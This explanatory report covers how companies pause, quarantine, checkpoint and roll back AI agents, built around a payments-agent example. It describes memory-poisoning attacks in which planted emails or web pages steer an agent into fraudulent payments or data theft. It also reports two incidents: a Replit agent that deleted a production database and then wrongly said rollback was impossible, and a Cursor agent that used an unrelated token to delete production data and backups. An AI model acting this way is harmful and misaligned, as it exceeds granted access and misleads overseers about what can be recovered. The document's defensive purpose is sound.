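Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't stop the thieves from using the data they had already copied. They searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, and these credentials kept working until their owners changed them. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

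A service that Drift's customers relied on disappeared at short notice because of a fault elsewhere. For them, the effect was much like having an AI shut down for misbehaviour, though nobody accused Drift's AI of misbehaving. Losing a website chat service for a few weeks is a nuisance, but a company can put up a contact form. If a payments service had held customers' tokens in the same way, they would have faced a much harder choice between continued theft and unpaid suppliers.

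### Quarantine in steps

If the manager isn't sure anything is wrong, the evidence may not justify cutting off all nine credentials. Quarantine can begin with a small restriction and tighten as suspicion grows.

| Step | What continues | What stops | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower duties | Payments to known suppliers | Payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details | The normal logs |
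| Held writes | Checking invoices and preparing payments | Payments, emails and record changes, until a person approves them | A list of everything the agent tried to do |
| Read-only access | Looking up records and answering questions | All payments, emails and record changes | Business records the agent can no longer alter, and a log of what it reads |
| Network isolation | At most, work inside the agent's own container | All contact with other systems | Memory, files and running programs |
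| Frozen state | Nothing | The agent and every program it started | An exact copy from the moment of the freeze |

*Narrower duties* disrupt work the least. If 2% of invoices come from new suppliers, about one an hour, holding those payments for half an hour will hardly matter. The restriction must also cover changes to existing suppliers' bank details, since an attacker could otherwise redirect a payment meant for a known supplier. The agent still edits its own memory at this step, so staff should copy the memory file before applying the restriction.

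With *held writes*, which a gate like Khan's can enforce, investigators also get new evidence. If the agent submits three more payments to the unknown supplier, investigators will see them in the queue before any money moves. However, staff have to spend time on approvals.

*Read-only access* saves that time but leaves the invoices unpaid. It can also leak data, because an agent that can open a web page can put a supplier's bank details in the address it requests. A read-only agent therefore shouldn't have unrestricted internet access.

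*Network isolation* suits a suspected hijacking because it cuts off an attacker who is directing the agent from outside. The operator first has to disable any task set to start when the agent goes silent, as with any other way of stopping it.

Freezing the agent's state before shutting anything down preserves the most evidence. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 49% of organisations said they cut agents off by disabling identities or revoking tokens, and 42% by terminating the computing environment where the agents run. Terminating the environment is fast, but it erases whatever existed only in memory. If an unexplained payment came from an instruction in an email that the agent had read but not yet saved, staff may never learn why the payment was made.

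Managers don't have to take the steps in order. A manager with good evidence of theft should go straight to isolation, because any milder step leaves an attacker with some access and time to notice the investigation.

#### Interventions on a single action

A company can also apply the same idea to individual actions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that a control system should be able to pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back an agent's actions, as well as allow or deny them.

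For the $48,000 payment to the unknown supplier, the system could *pause* the agent or *escalate* the payment to the finance manager. It could *narrow* the agent's permissions so it can't pay new suppliers. It could *modify* the request, perhaps by reducing it to a small test payment, or *defer* it until someone has phoned the supplier. If the payment had already gone out, the system could start a *rollback*.

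One of the "five planes" makes each decision, and the other four carry it out in the network, identity systems, devices and data. Because one plane decides for all four, the network should not still let the agent through after the identity system has blocked it. An action goes ahead only if every relevant plane allows it. The system can intervene at seven points in the agent's work, starting when the agent forms a plan, before it has asked to do anything.

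Tallam has built and tested the core program that makes the decisions, which takes a few millionths of a second per decision. The complete system hasn't been benchmarked with live agents, so the six interventions are a useful list of options but not yet a proven defence.

#### Cutting the link to the model

An operator can also cut the agent's connection to the model without changing its access, which is one of the measures in the National Cyber Security Centre's August 2026 advice. The advice followed a government-backed assessment in July. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, researchers in that assessment counted 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations.

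To allow such a cut, the centre recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also advises blocking all network connections by default and allowing only those the agent needs, and warns against relying on the safeguards built into a model or framework. A company that has followed this advice already has a short list of connections to close, so it doesn't have to find them during the emergency.

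Cutting the link between the model and the harness is a good way to stop an agent that is making bad decisions, because the harness gets no new decisions to carry out. It does little to stop an attacker who has copied a token, because the agent's credentials still work without the company's model. The centre's advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it.

### How quickly companies say they can revoke access

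Only 6% of organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, according to Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and Britain in October 2026. Only 17% gave each agent its own identity, and in telecommunications only 21% had a documented process for pausing an agent or revoking its access. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

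Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* gives much more optimistic figures, with 26% of companies able to revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Okta is also a vendor. Its respondents may have been better prepared, or the two surveys may have worded the question differently. Someone thinking of disabling one account will give a shorter time than someone thinking of nine credentials, their refresh tokens and a queue of accepted payments.

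Disabling an agent's account may not stop what it is already doing. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the security vendor Delinea, reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end an active session. It also reports that 42% had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended.

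Slow revocation undermines the stopping rules, which assume losses end when the manager decides to stop. If the payments company needs three hours to cut off a hijacked agent that steals $50,000 an hour, it loses another $150,000 after the decision. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live incident. But the published revocation times are only what respondents said they could achieve, and a company that wants to know its own time would have to measure it.

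## Saving state so that work can restart

A company that has prepared well can cut off the payments agent in minutes. How soon it can resume processing invoices depends on whether the agent's unfinished work was saved somewhere that survives the shutdown.

### Crash-only software

Most programs can stop either through a clean shutdown, in which they first save their files and close their connections, or through a crash, in which they end without doing so. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed eliminating the clean shutdown. Nobody can build a large system that never crashes, so every program needs code that recovers from a crash anyway. If that code is good enough, operators can always stop the program by crashing it and start it by running the recovery code.

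This can even save time. In a casual comparison, Candea and Fox found that Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but only 48 seconds to restart after a crash. The recovery code also becomes more reliable, because it runs at every start and its faults show up during normal operation.

A crash-only program's off switch is outside the program and uses none of its code. For example, an operator can switch off the virtual machine the program runs on. This matters when an agent is suspect, because a shutdown procedure that asks the agent to save its work first relies on the agent to do so correctly.

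The program has to keep all important state in a separate store, such as a database. Each request must carry the information a new copy of the program would need to complete it, including whether the request is safe to repeat.

Candea and Fox also observed that when a restart causes little disruption, operators can restart a component they only suspect is faulty, as the first stopping rule implies. In early tests where they deliberately introduced faults, a system that restarted individual components completed 78% more requests than one that didn't.

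Crash-only design was meant for web services with short tasks, and Candea and Fox expected it to slow them down somewhat. It also doesn't handle errors in the data, or components that keep running but give wrong results. A hijacked payments agent could have both problems. If the cause is in its saved state, the agent will restart quickly but will still be hijacked.

### Recovery in Anthropic's Managed Agents

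Managed Agents, a hosted service that Anthropic described in April 2026, applies much of this approach to AI agents. In the first design, a session was lost when its container failed, and stuck sessions were hard to diagnose. Anthropic says a harness fault, lost network data and a dead container all looked the same from outside. Looking inside meant opening a container that often held a customer's data.

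The current design has three separate parts: the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is a log that the system can add to but not rewrite. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), it records every model call, tool call and result. The harness runs the loop, and the sandbox is the container in which Claude runs code and edits files. Each part can fail without making the others fail.

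If the sandbox fails, recovery takes three steps:

1. The harness sends a command to the sandbox with `execute(name, input)`, and the call fails.
2. The harness passes the failure to Claude as an ordinary tool error.
3. If Claude decides to try again, `provision({resources})` builds a new container from a standard recipe.

If the harness fails, a new one takes over:

1. `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for the session.
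2. `getSession(id)` retrieves the log.
3. The harness resumes from the last event and records each new one with `emitEvent(id, event)`.

Another call, `getEvents()`, lets the harness read selected parts of the log, such as the events just before a mistake. Nothing in the harness needs to be saved, so an operator could stop the payments agent's harness without warning and start another later.

A container rebuilt from the standard recipe works, but it may still lack files the agent has created. Anthropic saves the container when a session goes idle, so a failure in the middle of a long job could lose recent files. A tool error also doesn't show whether the command took effect before the container died, so retrying the command still risks running it twice.

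An operator who waits until a session is marked idle to shut it down can still interrupt work. Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that a session may have this status while a workflow it started is still open.

### What a checkpoint must hold

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of state from which work can restart. For an agent, it needs at least six parts.

| Part | In the payments agent | What goes wrong without it |
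|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages and tool results for each open invoice | The agent repeats its checks and asks suppliers questions they have already answered |
| Memory | The file of supplier exceptions | The agent mishandles about eight invoices a day |
| Files | Downloaded invoices, draft emails and the table of payment dates | The agent follows a plan that refers to files it no longer has |
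| Task ledger | The 60 open invoices and the stage each has reached | Some invoices are never finished, and the agent starts others again |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions and tool settings | The restored agent behaves differently, and nobody can reproduce the fault |
| Position in external systems | The last email read, the last bank entry checked and the idempotency keys in use | The agent skips or rereads emails and can't match its payments to the bank's |

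If a checkpoint saves only the summary of the conversation that the harness made when the context window filled up, an investigator who needs a supplier's exact words may not find them. Managed Agents keeps the original events in the session log, even if the harness later removes them from the model's context.

An agent's version also covers its whole configuration, which Anthropic describes as a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails. Suppose someone tightens the payments agent's instructions on Tuesday after it makes a duplicate payment. If an engineer restores all of Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the old instructions will come back too. Recording the version lets the engineer choose between reproducing the fault and running the corrected agent.

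The six parts also have to describe the same moment. If the ledger dates from noon and the conversation from 9 a.m., the agent may see a pending task to query an invoice that the ledger already lists as paid. Credentials should stay out of the checkpoint so that restoring it doesn't bring back authority that someone has withdrawn.

### How often to save

Each save takes time, but saving less often means losing more work at each stop. The *Young–Daly rule* balances the time spent saving against the work lost. Let *δ* (delta) be the time one save takes, *M* the average time between stops, and *τ* (tau) the interval between saves.

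Saving uses up a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the agent's time. A stop comes halfway through an interval on average, so it loses *τ*/2 of work, and stops waste a fraction *τ*/(2*M*) in all. The total waste is therefore about

*δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*)

which is smallest when the two terms are equal:

*τ* ≈ √(2*δM*)

J. W. Young published the rule in 1974 and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, derives it this way for supercomputers, where a large job may fail every few hours.

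If a save takes 5 seconds and the payments agent stops once every 24 hours on average, *τ* is about 930 seconds, or 15.5 minutes. The average stop then loses nearly eight minutes of work, or about six invoices. Saving and lost work together take up about 1% of the agent's time.

A more reliable agent can save less often. If it stops once every 30 days, the rule gives an interval of about 85 minutes, which minimises the average loss. But a stop just before a save would lose about 85 minutes of records, and the company's recovery point objective limited any loss to one hour. The company should therefore save at least once an hour.

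The rule treats stops as random, but managers often stop agents after an alert or before an update. Before an update, there is time for an extra save. If an agent's saves take seconds, a company loses little by saving more often than the rule requires.

Young's rule for choosing the checkpoint interval covers only computation that the agent can repeat. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) explains that Young's derivation minimises total lost time. A payment sent two minutes after the last save isn't lost time, and restoring the checkpoint doesn't reverse it.

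Saving every minute instead of every 15 would reduce the number of such payments but not eliminate them. The harness should instead log each external action just before it starts, as in at-most-once execution, and again when the reply arrives. If the worker is stopped between the two entries, staff at least know which payment to look up at the bank.

### Choosing a restore point after a mistake

After a power cut, an agent should restart from its latest checkpoint, but that checkpoint may be useless if the agent has made a mistake. For example, if the agent misread a contract on Monday and has applied the wrong discount ever since, the checkpoint from Thursday morning already contains the error. Two systems published in 2026 try to find a better restore point automatically.

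#### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back and how far. The system saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the agent's working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it reads a list describing what happened after each checkpoint and picks a checkpoint to return to. It also writes a short note on what it has learned, such as an idea that turned out to be wrong.

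The system then restores the conversation and the folder together and adds the note. Earlier tool results come from the log, so restoring doesn't run those tools again.

The researchers tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments they built, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run failed after five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, an older model, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks by carrying on and 87.8% with AgentRewind.

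In one task, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately broken. A wrong setting overwrote those six. When the agent carried on, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. When it started over after each failure, it got the originals back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts succeeded. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

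The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on without going back | 62.2% |
| It went back with conversation, files and note | 87.8% |
| The files stayed as they were | 43.9% |
| The conversation stayed as it was | 65.9% |
| It went back without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than restoring neither, because the restored agent acted on an outdated description of its folder. A business that reloads an agent's memory but leaves its task records unchanged could create the same mismatch.

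The MettleBench results probably overstate AgentRewind's benefit, because many of the tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo, and going back helps most with those. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also received notice of its failures on both benchmarks, whereas the payments agent may not learn of a wrong discount until a supplier complains.

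#### Rollback-Induced Reflection

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives these decisions to separate components that use the same model as the agent. The agent can ask to go back, but a reviewer decides. The reviewer also checks progress on its own schedule, usually every four to eight steps, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is repeating itself without making progress.

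If the reviewer approves, a selector narrows the history to the stretch that probably caused the failure. It then searches that stretch for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

The memory that survives a rollback contains the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an explanation of the last failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because restoring the checkpoint has just changed it. If the payments agent had fetched a contract and then been restored to a point before that, its memory could record where the contract was, but not that the agent had it open.

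The explanation of a failure must also include the conditions under which it happened. A note that "the bank search doesn't work" might stop the agent from ever searching again, when the real problem was an expired login.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks in a text-based simulation, simulated science experiments, and questions that required web searches and other tools. With Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of their three models, an agent without a recovery method completed 71.9% of tasks on average across the three benchmarks. The best rival method reached 73.5%, and the new system reached 76.5%. The new system scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, a method that restarts the task with written lessons scored highest.

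The memory and checkpoint restoration both contributed. On the science tasks, the same model completed 75.6% with the memory alone, 74.2% with restoration alone and 79.7% with both. The full system restored a checkpoint only about 1.3 times per task, compared with 3.1 for a competing system that also restores checkpoints.

#### Why neither suits a suspect agent

Both systems address task errors, such as a wrong setting or a fruitless search. They restore only environments they control, and Yu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email.

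These ways of choosing a checkpoint would also fail against deliberate misconduct. AgentRewind lets the agent pick the checkpoint and write a note to its restored self, so a hijacked agent could carry the attacker's instructions through the restoration. A separate reviewer is somewhat safer, but this one runs on the same model as the agent and reads the same history, including any instructions an attacker planted there. When the finance manager suspects the payments agent, a person should choose the checkpoint, and nothing the agent has written since that checkpoint should be kept without a check.

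### When the saved memory is corrupt

Suppose the agent sent $48,000 to a supplier nobody recognised, and investigators trace the payment to a note in its memory file that this supplier is a new branch of an existing one and needs no purchase order. The agent wrote the note eight weeks ago, after reading an email from a fraudster. Every checkpoint since then contains the note, so if the agent were restored from last night's copy, it could pay the fraudster again.

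Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem for *silent errors*, which damage a computation without interrupting it. Ordinary checkpointing relies on people noticing a failure at once. If they notice it only after the next checkpoint is saved, that checkpoint is unusable. Keeping many checkpoints helps only if someone can tell which is the last good one.

Corrupted notes are hard to recognise by reading them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note looks like any other. When a user asks an unrelated question about backups weeks later, the agent recalls the note and sends the user's data to the attacker.

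#### Keeping the evidence

Before anyone deletes the note, staff should copy the memory file, its earlier versions and the session logs to a place where the agent can't write. They may need the copies to find related notes, make an insurance claim or show that the agent was deceived.

The storage system may delete some of this state unless the company exports it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit, linked to the session that made the change. The service may delete a version after 30 days, although it always keeps recent versions of a memory still in use. The exceptions file changes three times a week, so without an export, the version from eight weeks ago could be gone.

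Deleting a single memory leaves its versions in place, but deleting the whole store removes them too. Redacting an old version removes its content but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Staff should therefore export the store before deleting or redacting anything in it.

#### Dating the corruption

With a version history, staff can look for the earliest version that contains the note, identify the session that wrote it, and read that session's log to find the email. They then know when the false information entered memory, which may be long before the first bad payment. The company needs a checkpoint from before the note was written.

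Without a version history, staff can search the daily checkpoints to find when the note first appeared. They open one from the middle of the period, check whether it contains the note, and repeat the process with the half in which the note must have first appeared. For 14 months of daily checkpoints, this takes about nine checks. It works if the note stayed in the file after the agent wrote it and kept roughly the same wording.

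#### Tracing what came from it

The agent may have used the note to write others. It might have added the fraudster to a list of trusted suppliers or told a helper agent to skip the purchase-order check. Automatic memory cleanup can also spread the false claim. Anthropic's Dreaming process reviews past sessions and memories for patterns and writes a condensed set of memories to a new store. It leaves the original store unchanged, so the company can still go back to it, but the new store may contain the false claim in different words.

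The best protection is to record where each note came from when the agent writes it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes that a note based on untrusted material should keep that material's low trust level, however the agent rewrites it. A note taken from an unknown sender's email could then never authorise a payment by itself, and neither could a summary of it.

Recording where each memory entry came from also makes bad entries easier to remove. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, includes a test in which researchers planted 30 malicious entries in a memory store and tried seven ways of removing them. They scored each method on how well it removed bad entries, kept good ones and prevented the bad ones from coming back. Doing nothing and erasing everything both scored zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored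 highest, at 0.64 out of 1.

It removed four of the five kinds of entry, including dormant ones. The fifth kind was a malicious instruction inside an otherwise true note from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the instruction without also destroying the true part. The *memorywire* tool sets such notes aside for a person to check. At the payments company, an example would be an email from a real supplier's hacked mailbox that gives a correct delivery date and a false bank account.

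A test of thirty entries is small, and the wider evidence is also limited. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on agents that learn from experience and related systems, and found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returned once the agent resumed learning. A repair has to cover every place where the bad information could be used again, even though an attacker needs only one route to succeed.

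#### Weighing an older checkpoint against lost work

The company can restore the memory file from just over eight weeks ago or keep the current file and delete the false note. Deleting one note is quicker, but it leaves behind any related note that the investigators missed. The older file contains none of these notes, provided the date is right.

The agent adds three notes a week, so rolling back eight weeks loses about 24 of its 180 notes. If suppliers' exceptions come up equally often, the agent would mishandle about one invoice a day until someone replaced those notes. A clerk who spent ten minutes checking each note against its original source could restore the good ones in four hours. This would cost much less than another $48,000 payment.

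If the investigators aren't sure of the date, it also makes sense to choose an earlier one, because going back another four weeks loses only 12 more notes, or two hours of checking. Even rebuilding all 180 would take about 30 hours, less than half the time clerks would need to pay one day's invoices by hand.

These figures hold only if the company can restore the agent's memory separately from the ledger. The agent has handled 16,000 invoices in 40 working days, and restoring the ledger from eight weeks ago would leave thousands of paid invoices marked as unpaid. Staff should keep the current ledger and compare it with the bank's records. They should discard the agent's recent conversations, which may repeat the false claim, and have it recheck the open invoices against the original documents.

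AgentRewind's results suggest that mixing state from different dates is risky. The old memory file can be safely combined with a current ledger only if its notes describe lasting facts, such as which supplier bills in two currencies. A note like "the March invoice is still in dispute" would mislead the agent, so the invoice's status belongs in the ledger.

The company also has to remove the fraudster's email from the mailbox before the agent restarts, or the agent may read it and write the same note again. For the first few days after the restart, a person should approve the agent's payments. Whichever checkpoint the company restores, it needs to take compensating actions for payments the agent has already made because of the note.

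#### Checking memory before saving it

A company can limit how far back it has to go by checking the agent's memory before each save and keeping the last copy that passed. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a version of the Young–Daly rule for this. If a check takes time *V* and corruption happens once every *M*ₛ on average, the best interval is

*τ* ≈ √(*M*ₛ(*V* + *δ*))

The factor of 2 in the original rule disappears because corruption goes unnoticed until the next check, so the whole interval is lost instead of half. If a clerk needs ten minutes for a check and corruption happens every 90 days, *τ* is about 19 hours, so a daily check would be reasonable.

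The formula assumes that the check catches every error. A clerk who reads a plausible note about a new branch may well approve it, so the clerk should phone the supplier about anything that affects where money goes. The company can also keep suppliers' bank details in a separate store that the agent can read but not change, which Anthropic's service allows. A false note could still mislead the agent, but it couldn't replace the stored details.

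## Reversing what the agent has already done

Deleting the false note from the payments agent's memory prevents another payment to the fraudster, but the company still has to recover the $48,000 the agent already sent. Whether it can do so depends on the kind of action the agent took and on what the company set up beforehand.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is *restorable* if someone can put back exactly what was there. If the agent overwrites a contract in a folder that keeps old versions, a clerk can bring back the earlier one. An effect is *compensable* if nobody can erase it but a new action (a *compensating action*) can offset it at a limited cost. A refund offsets a payment, although both stay on the bank statement. An effect is *irreversible* if nothing can make up for it. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the competitor may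 still know them after the message is deleted.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds a labelling scheme for agents' tools around these classes. It adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as lookups, and another for effects that are hard to recover from because doing so requires a person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work.

One account sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. If the payments agent changes a supplier's delivery address and the company has a saved copy of the old one, a clerk can normally restore it. But if a parcel has already gone to the new address, restoring the record doesn't bring the parcel back.

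Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that connect agents to other software. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115, or 57%, irreversible. These labels are drafts made with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the 73 that differed were stricter. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, and it does not measure how often agents use them.

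Under the suggested scheme, an agent takes restorable actions freely, asks a person before taking compensable ones, and never takes irreversible ones alone. These requests can be frequent. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's approval rules would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Payments are compensable, so the payments agent would have to ask about all 400 invoices a day. The scheme therefore also lets an agent act without asking within a budget that someone has approved in advance.

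### Sagas

A database usually groups related changes into a *transaction*. Either all of the changes take effect or none do, and other users see none of them until the whole group is finished. The payments agent can rarely work this way, because its bank, mailbox and accounting system belong to different organisations, and one job can take days.

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, the *saga*, in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the steps, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are their compensating actions, and the job fails after step *j*, the whole sequence is

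*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can act on it before the saga is complete.

#### A batch of deposits

Suppose the purchasing team cancels three orders on Monday, but the payments agent misses the cancellations and pays deposits on those orders on Tuesday. The finance manager notices after the agent's fifth step, so the company starts undoing the steps from there.

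| Step | What the agent did | Compensating action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emailed delivery dates to the warehouse | Send a correction | The warehouse changes its schedule |
| 4 | Paid a toolmaker $25,000 | Ask for a refund | The toolmaker returns $16,000 |
| 3 | Paid a label printer $6,000 | Ask for a refund | The refund fails |
| 2 | Paid a paint supplier $19,000 | Ask for a refund | The supplier returns $19,000 |
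| 1 | Moved $50,000 from the reserve account to the payments account | Move it back | Only $35,000 is available |

After receiving the deposit, the toolmaker bought $9,000 of steel and cut it to size. The cutting can't be undone, so the two companies agree on a partial refund. If the company might need the tool next year, it could instead reinstate the order and pay the rest, since completing a saga is sometimes cheaper than undoing it.

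The label printer agrees to return the money, but its bank rejects the transfer. The software can retry with the same idempotency key, and after a few failures it should pass the problem to a person. Meanwhile, it can continue with the paint supplier, whose refund doesn't depend on the printer's.

Undoing the first step does depend on all the refunds. If the software moved the full $50,000 back to the reserve account, the payments account would be $15,000 short, and the bank might reject genuine payments the next day. The software should instead move back the $35,000 that has arrived and record the rest as $6,000 still owed and $9,000 spent on steel. If it had started by undoing the first step, the payments account would have been short by the full $50,000.

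The company doesn't end up where it was on Monday, and the finance manager has to decide whether the result is acceptable. That decision is easier if the company has already set a limit on what it will write off and chosen who can approve more.

#### Undoing other people's work

Reversing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

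In a test with Git, a program that tracks changes to code, the researchers tried to undo the agent's change with a command that removes the latest change from a branch. A colleague had added a change after the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

A reversal is safer if it first checks that the agent's change is still the current one. If the agent replaced a supplier's phone number, the software should restore the old number only if the record still contains the number the agent entered. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in a small database. The reversal restored the old value if nobody had changed the agent's entry, and otherwise left the entry alone. But the tests made other people's edits one at a time, so they don't show what happens if someone edits the record during the reversal.

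### Replit, PocketOS and Knight Capital

#### Replit, July 2025

A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. A *production* database is the one a live service uses, rather than a development copy. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work.

In posts that the AI Incident Database and LatestLY reproduce, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that this was wrong and the rollback did work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted production data. Fortune describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

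A company should therefore find out what it can recover from the storage system itself or the people who run it, rather than from the agent that caused the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost even though it could be restored. The opposite mistake could be worse, because a company that believes an agent when it wrongly says a backup exists may let it go ahead with something dangerous.

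Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how users can restore a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data on April 24. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

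The agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. One request deleted the production data along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't see their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

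Railway recovered the data, according to an April 27 post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. It doesn't specify which copy Railway used. PocketOS had no access to the disaster backups and didn't know whether they could help, so its customers still spent the weekend without their records.

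A credential that can delete data must not be able to delete its backup. Storing the backup elsewhere isn't enough if the same credential works in both places. Customers also need to know in advance how to access the backup and how long a restore will take.

#### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a large US stock broker whose software sent customers' orders to exchanges automatically. A failure in this software cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

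Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched that function on, so marked orders that reached the eighth server started the old function. It was meant to stop once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and hadn't retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

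While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Marked orders that arrived afterward started the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The SEC found that removing the code had made the problem worse, but didn't estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

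Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle the work it will receive now. The payments company's earlier version could also fail if suppliers had since switched to a new invoice format. Before a rollback, staff should stop the incoming work, then try the old version on a few current examples. Knight had no written procedures for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

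Knight could in principle compensate for its trades, since a broker can sell shares it bought by mistake. But the sale price depends on the market at the time, so the cost had no known limit.

### Preparing for a reversal

Most of what makes an action reversible has to be in place before the agent acts. Each preparation slows something down.

| Preparation | How it helps | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
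| Log of causes | Staff can find every action that followed from one error | A short extra write for each action |
| Soft deletion | Staff can bring back deleted data for a set period | None for the agent, but storage stays full for longer |
| Staged changes | A person can discard a bad change before it takes effect | Changes wait for a reviewer |
| Outbox | Messages and payments can be cancelled together | They wait until the agent has finished the task |
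| Delay on large transfers | Staff can cancel a payment instead of asking for a refund | Up to a day for each affected payment |
| Separate backups | Staff can restore data the agent has destroyed | None in daily work, though restoring takes time |

A *log of causes* records each action, what led to it, the value it replaced and the action that would reverse it. In the fraud example, the agent handled 16,000 invoices while the false note was in its memory. If the log links each payment to the notes the agent had read, staff can search for the payments linked to the false note. Without those links, staff would have to check every invoice, which would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes each. The harness should record what the agent read, because the model's own explanation of a payment may be wrong.

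*Soft deletion* hides data at first and destroys it only after a waiting period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions by programs took effect at once. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to a customer who had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the 48-hour period now applied to both kinds of deletion.

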